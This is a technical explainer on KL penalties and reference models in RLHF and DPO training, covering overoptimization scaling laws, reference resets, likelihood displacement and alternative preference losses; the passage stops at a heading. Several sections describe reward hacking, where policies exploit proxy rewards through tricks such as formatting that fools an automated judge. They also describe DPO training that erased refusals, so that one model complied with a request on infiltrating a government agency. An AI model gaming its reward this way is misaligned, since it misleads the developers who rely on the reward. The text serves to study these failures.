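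Lambert argues that this gap between the two copies makes agent training runs fail, rather than distance from the initial model. In TMAX, training was stable when tasks took fewer than five turns and became less stable when they took more than ten. These measures help keep training stable, but like clipping they compare the policy with a recent version of itself, so the policy can satisfy all of them and still end up far from the initial model.

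### What the penalty does to true reward

Developers originally added the penalty to prevent overoptimization, but measuring whether it works requires knowing the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, using both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

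Let d be the square root of the reverse KL from the initial policy. The gold score, measured relative to that policy, closely followed

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n,
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each setup. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before true reward fell. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

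Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the reference model than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A KL value is therefore a poor measure of how hard a policy has exploited its reward unless the training method is also known. Some changes to the policy increase KL without affecting reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty, then tested several penalty sizes. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to the initial policy, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The proxy score at each distance was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened.

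A possible reason follows from the formula for π*, which gives the policy with the highest proxy reward at its distance from the reference. A penalty therefore pushes training toward more proxy reward per nat, but nothing in the objective ensures that the extra proxy reward reflects real improvement. The result comes from one setup, though, and the researchers warned that it might be sensitive to training settings. They also noted that the way PPO restrains each update slows the growth of KL from the initial policy, and that this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they didn't know.

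Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. In their model, rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the reward model learns from M comparisons, and the policy has a KL budget of K nats. The largest possible gain in true reward is then at most

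σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a case that reaches this bound up to a constant factor. The useful budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 nats of extra distance, and spending more than the data supports risks overoptimization.

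Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly as √(log M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. This fit clearly better than growth proportional to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy the data could not distinguish √(log M) from log M. They optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting a fixed pool of responses according to the π* formula, so they have not tested the law on a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The theory also assumes light-tailed rewards, which excludes the extreme errors in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

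The penalty is therefore a way to choose how far to optimize. A suitable distance from the reference model depends on how good the reward model is, so no single β or KL budget will suit every run.

### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

The penalty is less needed when a program checks the answers, because there is no learned reward model to exploit. Lambert gives this as the reason the penalty now plays a smaller role. The penalty discourages the long chains of reasoning that the reference model rarely produces, slows improvement, and requires keeping a second model in memory to score every response.

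| Recipe | β | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 0.001 | Latest policy, renewed every 400 steps |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B (2025) | 0.0001 | Recent policy, renewed when progress stalled |
| GLM-5, reasoning stage (2026) | No KL term | None |
| TMAX (2026) | 0 | None |

The sources disagree about whether the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are trained with the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Kimi report as an example of keeping the penalty for stability, while Lambert says the recipes from K2 to K3 have none. They may be describing different releases. Ackermann and colleagues also list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the recipes that dropped the penalty. These examples show that capable open models can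 be trained without a penalty, but they are too few to show how common each choice is.

Dropping the penalty involves a trade-off. Lambert, who worked on TMAX, reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out. GLM-5's developers found that training for one goal after another eroded earlier skills, so they added a final distillation stage to recover them, with checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. A policy that learns from its own samples may stay fairly close to the reference even without a penalty. In a run of OLMo 2 7B with β = 0, the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated, while the reward kept climbing.

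Developers who keep a penalty do so mainly for stability. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* argues that dropping it makes sense for a pretrained model that hasn't yet learned to reason in writing. The NVIDIA team started from a model that already could, and found that a small penalty helped prevent entropy collapse, in which the policy settles on a few outputs and stops exploring. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.005 also stabilized otherwise unstable runs when the training data came from copies of the policy 5 to 20 updates old, provided the estimator was K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

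### Resetting the reference removes the bound

Both recipes in the table that keep a penalty also replace the reference model during training. NVIDIA's team did this by hand when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and reset the optimizer's state at the same time. One of these resets restored the model's coding performance after a sharp drop.

Resets also weaken the penalty's limit on drift from the original reference. Ackermann and colleagues show that if training reaches the optimum before each reset, the policy after i rounds is the same as the optimum under a penalty of β/i toward the original reference. In the three-response example, one round at β = 1 raises the probability of C from 1% to 12%. Making the result the new reference and training again at β = 1 raises it to 59%, the same as training from the original reference at β = 0.5. The logged KL from the latest reference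 would be 0.67 nats, but the policy is 2.21 nats from the original. After ten rounds, C is practically certain and the logged KL is almost zero.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 26 such rounds. If each had reached its optimum, the coefficient of 0.001 would have been equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.00004 on a penalty measured against the original model. If the number of resets is unlimited, the penalty doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the original model, although it may still slow the movement. Anyone who needs to know that distance has to keep a copy of the original model and measure the distance separately.

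Resets can nevertheless improve true reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. With resets, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, up from 62%. Resets made no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lowering β did not match the gain on Pythia, even though both approaches have the same optimum in theory, so the path that training took mattered as well as the objective. The researchers think that training for a long time between resets leads the policy to regions where the reward model is more accurate.

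### Narrowing onto shortcuts

Checked rewards remove only one cause of overoptimization. *ARMOR* describes training runs on mathematics in which accuracy kept rising on the training problems but fell on new ones. The reward was accurate on both, but the policy had come to rely on patterns that worked only on the training problems.

The researchers continued training Qwen2.5-Math-7B from its best checkpoint, using that checkpoint as the reference and varying the penalty weight β. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still collapsed, but later. With β at 1, accuracy held steady but stopped improving. Performance deteriorated rapidly when they used the original pretrained model as the reference instead.

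Raising β sharply reduced reverse KL in these runs but had much less effect on forward KL. The penalty for narrowing can be small. Suppose a family of shortcuts makes up 20% of the reference's solutions to a problem, and the policy comes to use only those, in their original proportions. Its reverse KL is then log(5), or 1.6 nats, however many other methods it has dropped, while its forward KL is infinite. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.16, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

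ARMOR adds one correct response written by the reference to each group of training responses, removes the penalty, and optimizes a mixture of the policy and the reference. Average accuracy across three mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 45.8% for the Qwen2.5 model, and from 45.6% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The team chose checkpoints by their score on one of the three benchmarks, which inflates that score, but accuracy rose on the other two as well. Without the added responses, training eventually collapsed again. The source of the samples, an implicit limit, therefore did the most to keep the policy from narrowing, which the explicit penalty had failed to do.

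### Penalizing the gradient instead

Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that doesn't involve a reference model. They argue that errors in a reward often appear as sharp peaks, where a small change in the response, such as a formatting trick that fools an automated judge, greatly changes the score. Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective, which steers training toward flatter regions. To estimate the penalty's effect, it computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and takes the difference. In their mathematics runs, this increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took over seven seconds.

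They compared the methods on Qwen2.5 models, tuning each method's strength for the general-instruction tests. The instruction scores are the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference response, and the GSM8K scores are the percentage of mathematics problems answered correctly.

| Test | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, 3B model | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
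| GSM8K, exact checking, 0.5B model | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, weak AI judge, 1.5B model | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty helped greatly when the policy could fool the reward, but it did harm when a program checked the small model's answers. This fits what developers generally do, which is to keep the penalty for learned rewards and drop it for rewards checked by a program. Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in all three cases.

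The evidence covers only models with up to 3 billion parameters, and the supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete. Gradient regularization could also fail if a reward had a broad, flat region of wrong answers, since it would steer the policy there. A KL penalty discourages any departure from the reference model, including a loss of refusals that the reward doesn't measure. Gradient regularization has no term for such a loss, and Ackermann and colleagues tested response quality and mathematics, not whether the models still refused harmful requests.

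## The reference term in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the reference model and drops the penalty, while gradient regularization does the reverse. The DPO loss uses the reference model's probability for every training response but has no term that measures KL divergence. Many descriptions of DPO nevertheless treat β as the setting that decides how far the model may move, as if it still multiplied a KL penalty.

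### From a penalty to a margin

The derivation starts from the optimal policy under the KL penalty, solved for the reward:

r(y) = β · log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z.

Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, works through the remaining steps. DPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response y_w to response y_l is

σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ).

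Now substitute the first formula for each reward. The term β · log Z depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and cancels. This leaves

σ( β · log[π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · log[π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and adjusts that model to maximize the probability of the recorded preferences. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

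This last step removes the penalty. Until then, π* was the solution to a problem that penalized distance from the reference model. The new loss measures only how well the model predicts which of two responses people preferred. Log Z also cancels. Z makes the probabilities of all responses add up to one, so Z and a known reward together determine each response's log-ratio. Without Z, the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios.

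To compute the DPO loss for a pair of responses, a program needs the log-probability of each response under both the trained model and the reference model. For each response, it subtracts the reference log-probability from the trained model's to get a log-ratio. It then subtracts the rejected response's log-ratio from the preferred one's, multiplies this margin by β and applies the logistic function. It never samples from the trained model, so it cannot estimate the reverse KL. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, β is the coefficient of the KL penalty in the original objective, but in the DPO loss it scales the margin between the log-ratios.

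### What the margin leaves free

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses probabilities of 10% each. (Real responses are far less likely, but only the ratios matter.) Two very different models can then have the same loss.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0 | 0.693 |
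| Log-ratios +2 and −2 | 74% | 1.4% | 25% | 4 | 0.513 |
| Log-ratios −2 and −6 | 1.4% | 0.02% | 98.6% | 4 | 0.513 |

In the last row, both responses have lost probability to responses that do not appear in the loss. If the other responses all grew in proportion, the reverse KL from the reference would be 0.18 nats. If a single response that the reference gave once in a million samples took all 98.6% of the probability outside the pair, it would be about 13.6 nats. The loss is 0.513 in both cases. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also pointed out, soon after DPO appeared, that keeping the ratio of two responses' probabilities near the reference's ratio does not keep either probability near its original value.

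Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give an even simpler example, a dataset with two records, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. A third response, C, never appears in the data. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B minimizes the loss, but so does one that puts nearly all its probability on C.

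### Near-certain preferences

If people prefer one response with probability p, the loss for that pair is lowest when the margin is log[p/(1 − p)]/β. For β = 0.1, that is about 14 nats at p = 0.8 and about 46 at p = 0.99. At p = 1 it is infinite whatever the value of β. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) concluded that when one response is always preferred, the optimal policy never produces the other, however strong the KL penalty in the original objective.

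Unanimous preferences may be rare, but small samples can make ordinary ones look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer a response, all three raters in a sample will choose it about half the time, and a pair with only one label will always look unanimous.

RLHF faces the same problem in principle, but in practice developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite so that the KL penalty can still balance them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a reward model. They mention early stopping as a remaining safeguard and propose IPO, a loss with a finite target margin.

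How far the model moves from its reference depends on when the developer stops training, because the gradient of the loss never reaches zero. Its size with respect to the margin is β · σ(−β · margin), which shrinks as the margin grows but stays positive. If each step moves the margin in proportion to this gradient, the margin eventually grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

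### β also sets the pace

The factor of β in front of that gradient has another effect. A smaller β raises the margin at which the loss is lowest, but it also weakens every update. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models the outcome by assuming that training effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance τ. The margin reached is then

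(1/β) · log(β/τ − 1), for β above 2τ.

The tolerance τ stands for noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the length of the run, none of which appears in the loss. If β is below 2τ, the gradient is too weak from the start and the model hardly changes. Above 2τ, the margin increases until β is about 4.6τ and then declines. At β = 0.1, halving τ adds about 7 nats to the margin.

Kruzhilov tested how β affects distance from the reference model, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and plain gradient descent. The model stayed near the reference at the smallest values of β. KL divergence rose to 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002, then fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01. The more usual AdamW optimizer rescales the updates and hides much of the effect of small β, but the effect reappeared when β was very small.

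This helps explain why published accounts disagree about the effect of β. Lambert writes that β sets the KL distance explicitly, and that a larger value holds the model closer to the reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and *SP^2DPO* (2026) say the reverse, that a large β moves the policy aggressively and a small one keeps it near the reference. In Kruzhilov's runs, Lambert's account held for β values above the peak, and the opposite account held for values below it.

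The loss is also a poor measure of how far the model has moved, since it depends only on β times the margin. A margin of 4 at β = 0.1 gives the same loss as a margin of 8 at β = 0.05. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one had about three times the KL of the other, and their win rates on an instruction-following test differed by about 14 percentage points. On a second dataset, the KL differed tenfold. These experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights in each, so the size of the effect in larger runs is unknown.

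### A limit that holds only on the data

DPO restrains the model only on the responses in its dataset, even when β and the stopping time are well chosen. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that the reverse KL between the model and its reference can therefore be infinite, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalizes it.

The counterexample has three responses, and the reference model produces only the first two. Suppose DPO learns the rewards of those two almost perfectly, with each one too low by a small amount e. Each response then has exp(−e/β) times its probability under the ideal policy. The two ideal probabilities add up to one, so the learned ones add up to exp(−e/β), and the third response receives the remaining 1 − exp(−e/β). With e = 0.01, that is 9.5% when β = 0.1 and 63% when β = 0.01. Since the reference model never produces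 the third response, the reverse KL is infinite in both cases.

A real language model gives every sequence some probability, so its KL would be finite, but Song and colleagues' performance guarantee for DPO could still be weak. The guarantee multiplies the learning error by the largest probability ratio that any policy could have to the reference, and this ratio is enormous when the reference makes some responses extremely unlikely.

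RLHF does limit the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimal policy can gain at most 2R in reward over the reference. Its KL penalty can't exceed that gain, so its KL is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. This gives little protection if the reference does harm once in 10,000 tries, because 20 nats is more than twice the KL at which harm could become certain.

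DPO and RLHF agree exactly if β times the log-ratio matches the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, for every possible response, including responses nobody has compared. Song and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because supervised learning can at best be accurate on average over data like its training data.

HyPO, a proposed repair to direct preference optimization, adds a reverse KL penalty estimated from the model's own responses, which need no labels. The test used Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

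| Model | KL with DPO (nats) | KL with HyPO (nats) | Win rate with DPO | Win rate with HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 44.9 | 27.1 | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 69.0 | 49.0 | 44.4% | 50.5% |

The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so the larger DPO model had moved at least 1.3 nats per token from the reference model after a single pass over the data. Over five passes, HyPO kept the KL lower than DPO did. But even with HyPO's explicit penalty, a KL of 49 nats is far too large for any guarantee based on distance from the reference model.

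### When DPO and RLHF agree

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that DPO training might never produce the policy in Song and colleagues' counterexample. They instead study the policy that minimizes the DPO loss and find that this policy can fail even when the reference model covers every response equally.

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot adjust each log-ratio independently. Among the rewards the model can represent, DPO finds those that best predict the comparisons, giving more weight to the pairs that occur most often. In one example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and start out equally likely. Their probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, where θ is the model's only parameter. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first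 response and the third. To predict them, DPO raises θ, which also makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely. With β = 1, fitting those comparisons alone gives θ = 1. The probabilities become 67%, 9% and 24%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. Reinforcement learning on the true rewards would have lowered θ.

*Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* makes the related argument that constraints inevitable in any training run can undo the equivalence between DPO and RLHF.

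Preferences may also fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, they must then prefer A to C 94% of the time. If the actual figure is 85%, no set of rewards can reproduce all three numbers, even though the majority preferences all fit the order A, B, C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of this mismatch and proves that a larger language model cannot remove it. The problem also affects ordinary RLHF when it uses a Bradley–Terry reward model.

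Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate the difficulty in the reference. They argue that the two methods are equivalent only if, for every pair,

log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] > −(true reward of y_w − true reward of y_l)/β.

With β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty shifts the log-probability ratio between the chosen and rejected responses by 10 nats toward the chosen one. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 15 nats, which can easily happen with long texts, the optimal policy still favors it by 5 nats. A DPO model that matches this ratio has improved on the reference by 10 nats and has a low loss, but it is still more likely to generate the rejected response.

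Yang and colleagues' condition identifies when the optimal policy still ranks the two responses wrongly, but probably not when the two methods have different optimal policies. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the optimal policies are the same whenever preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, without requiring this condition on the reference. In the example, both policies would favor the rejected response by 5 nats.

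A model trained with direct preference optimization often favors the better response more than its reference model does, but still gives the worse response a higher probability. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured this in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with β = 0.1. On held-out pairs, the log-ratio was higher for the better response 72% of the time, but the model gave that response a higher probability only 49.5% of the time, up from 43.5% before training.

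### How training to refuse lowered refusal rates

The clearest safety failure comes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which used DPO to train two small chat models to refuse unsafe requests. On SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts one case in which Gemma at first refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after the training.

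Razin and colleagues call the cause likelihood displacement, meaning that the loss falls while the preferred responses become less likely, as in the last row of the table with β = 0.1. They reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" made "No" and "Never" more likely.

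A language model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next word by taking the inner product of that vector with a fixed-length vector for the word. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this can favor the opposite answer. Suppose the vector for "No" is (−1, 1), for "Never" (−2, 0) and for "Yes" (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). Moving the hidden embedding in that direction raises the score of "Yes", lowers that of "Never" and leaves that of "No" unchanged. If "No" starts at 90% and the others at 5% each, moving the embedding by twice that vector raises "Yes" to 75% and lowers "No" to 25%. The DPO loss still falls, because the margin between "No" and "Never"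 has grown by 4 nats.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings over all the tokens of the preferred response (H₊) and of the rejected one (H₋), and compute

H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖².

The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score measures how similarly the model represents the two responses in a preference pair. A higher score predicts more displacement. For example, two differently worded refusals could easily score high, and training the model to make one less likely would then make refusals less likely in general. The theory makes the simplifying assumption that training can set each hidden embedding freely. Even so, the score identified the pairs that caused the most displacement in real datasets, while other similarity measures did not.

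Removing the pairs with high scores before training prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred response directly. β and the reference were present throughout, so it was the choice of training pairs that kept these models near their original behavior.

Displacement may be harmless, as when the probability moves to a rewording of the preferred response, a case Razin and colleagues call benign. Song and colleagues show that it can even be useful, because if the dataset lacks the best response, a model that generalizes well should move probability away from both responses in a pair and toward the better one it has never seen. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports this kind of generalization after a single training step on one pair, which also raised the probability of responses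 similar in meaning to the preferred one and hardly changed unrelated responses. The same effect could lower the probability of a preferred response that resembles rejected responses elsewhere in the data.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

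As KL from the reference grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these results. In runs that moved far from the reference, the win rate often peaked after only a quarter of one pass over the data, then fell as the KL kept rising. The decline was smaller for larger models. β was clearly related to the final KL, so it gave developers some control over distance, but they couldn't use it to decide when to stop training. They couldn't use the training loss either, because it had little relation to the win rate.

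The researchers attribute the problem to how much the loss leaves unconstrained. In a small artificial test with a single preference between two sequences, DPO lowered the probability of both and moved a substantial share of that probability to sequences outside the dataset. In the larger experiments, the probability of preferred summaries also fell during training. As it fell, the win rate first improved and then declined, so displacement coincided with damage only after it had gone too far.

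Liu and colleagues examined how strongly the reference model should constrain the trained model. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 64,000 pairs and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following.

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

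The best values of β were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects had used, but they were close to values at which training failed. For Tulu 2, halving β from its best value left the model worse than before training, and halving it again made it unusable. With a smaller β, more tokens changed greatly in probability, which the researchers think made the model unstable.

They also tried stronger models as the reference, which helped only when the reference resembled the model being trained, probably in its architecture or pretraining data. With a stronger model as the reference, the log-ratios no longer start at zero, and the margin measures change relative to a model other than the one training started from.

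### What later work found

The models in these experiments are long out of date, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, from September 2026, still describes likelihood displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

The same month, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, reported safety training on pretrained models from eight open families, including Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. They first fine-tuned each model on general instructions, then applied DPO with a public dataset of safety preferences. DPO made the models much more resistant to harmful requests, but it also made them refuse more harmless ones and write worse answers. In Gemma 2, the preferred responses again became less likely. Varying β on Llama 3.1 did not predictably change the model's distance from the reference, and at β = 0.01 the quality of its answers collapsed, which made its safety score meaningless.

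DPO lowered refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments but raised them too far in Cherednichenko and Klypa's, possibly because the starting models differed. Razin and colleagues trained chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, while Cherednichenko and Klypa started from models with no safety training beyond what general instructions provide. In both cases, the change in behavior went well beyond what the training pairs specified.

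Cherednichenko and Klypa's method adds a separate penalty on each response's log-ratio, so lowering the probability of both responses in a pair now increases the loss. With this term, raising β steadily brought the model closer to the reference. The penalty still covers only responses in the dataset.

Other developers have worked on the data instead. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of teaching refusal with DPO. One used refusals written by people as the preferred responses, and the other used refusals that the fine-tuned model wrote when given a system prompt. The human refusals were improbable under the model, and training toward them caused excessive refusals and severe forgetting. Training on the model's own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without either side effect. Both versions used a reference model, so the difference came from how probable the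 preferred responses already were under the model.

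## Preference losses that alter or drop the reference

Researchers have tried to fix two problems with DPO by designing new losses. When one response in a pair always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling no matter how large the margin between the two grows. The loss also does not constrain responses outside the dataset, whatever the margin. Most of the new losses address the first problem but leave the second largely unsolved.

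### A finite target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) to keep the KL penalty effective when preferences are one-sided. IPO uses a response's win rate as its reward, which cannot exceed 1. The objective is

(average win rate against responses from the data source) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where τ is the penalty coefficient. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(win rate/τ) and rescales. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* uses this formula to separate two influences on the result: *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) traces the win rates to the competing responses in the data, and the starting weights to the reference.

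For one pair, the loss is

( [log-ratio of preferred response − log-ratio of rejected response] − 1/(2τ) )².

The IPO loss reaches zero when the margin is 1/(2τ), or 5 nats at τ = 0.1, and rises again beyond that. Further training therefore reduces an excessive margin, which never happens in DPO. Halving τ doubles this target margin, and conflicting labels lower it. If 80% of the labels favor one response, the best margin is 3 nats at τ = 0.1, compared with about 14 for DPO at β = 0.1.

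The target applies only to the margin. In the earlier DPO example, two models had a margin of 4, but one had moved nearly all its probability to responses outside the pair. At τ = 0.125, both have an IPO loss of zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* makes the same objection to IPO as to DPO. A model can also reach the target and still favor the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the reference favored that response by more than 1/(2τ).

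IPO's bounded reward has not prevented overoptimization in practice. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, note that in Rafailov and colleagues' summarization experiments, IPO deteriorated at high KL much as DPO did.

### A steeper price for large ratios

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, changes one line of DPO. Let z be a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference. DPO uses log z, and χPO uses z + log z:

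−log σ( β · [z_w + log z_w] − β · [z_l + log z_l] ),

where w marks the preferred response and l the rejected one. To bring z + log z to 10, a response must become about 8 times as likely. To bring log z alone to 10, it must become 22,000 times as likely. The change hardly affects rejected responses, because log z still falls without limit as z approaches zero. The full method therefore also clips the difference between the two terms at twice the maximum reward, and pairs beyond that point stop affecting training.

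The new formula corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of the KL and chi-squared divergences. For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy makes no response more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does, a cap like a quantilizer's. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 11, compared with up to 22,000 under KL alone. With these values, if the reference does harm once in 10,000 responses, the optimal policy does harm at most about 11 times in 10,000.

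Huang and colleagues show the benefit with an example in which the data don't cover some responses. Suppose the reference gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers once in 2,000 samples. One is worth 1 and the other is worth nothing, as are all remaining answers. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons may easily contain neither rare answer, and the fitted reward may then be higher for the worthless one. At β = 0.03, the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives the worthless rare answer 99.99% of the time. The χPO policy gives it 0.8% of the time and the decent answer almost always.

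The general guarantee compares the learned policy with any other policy. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the learned policy's average true reward falls short by at most roughly

V · exp(2R) · √( C · log(number of candidate policies) / n ).

Here C is the other policy's probability ratio to the reference, averaged over the other policy's own responses, and V limits the implicit rewards. C is 1 when the other policy is the reference itself, so with enough data χPO should do little worse than the model it started from. DPO's bound depends instead on the largest C among all the policies the model could represent.

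The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference wrote the responses in the dataset, and that the model can represent the ideal policy. It also assumes that β · (z + log z) differs by at most V between any two responses under any candidate policy. This last assumption already rules out ratios much above V/β. Huang and colleagues argue that it is harmless in theory, because the ideal policy satisfies it. A neural network trained on a finite dataset might still violate it on responses outside that dataset, where the clip has no effect. The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know.

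They tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | Win rate with χPO | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

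The two methods are indistinguishable at their best settings, but χPO tolerates long training and a small β much better, and its KL from the reference was much lower at the same β. Part of this difference may reflect a stronger penalty, since χPO adds a term to the KL penalty without reducing β. Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce the finding that χPO holds up over several passes.

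### Adding a likelihood term

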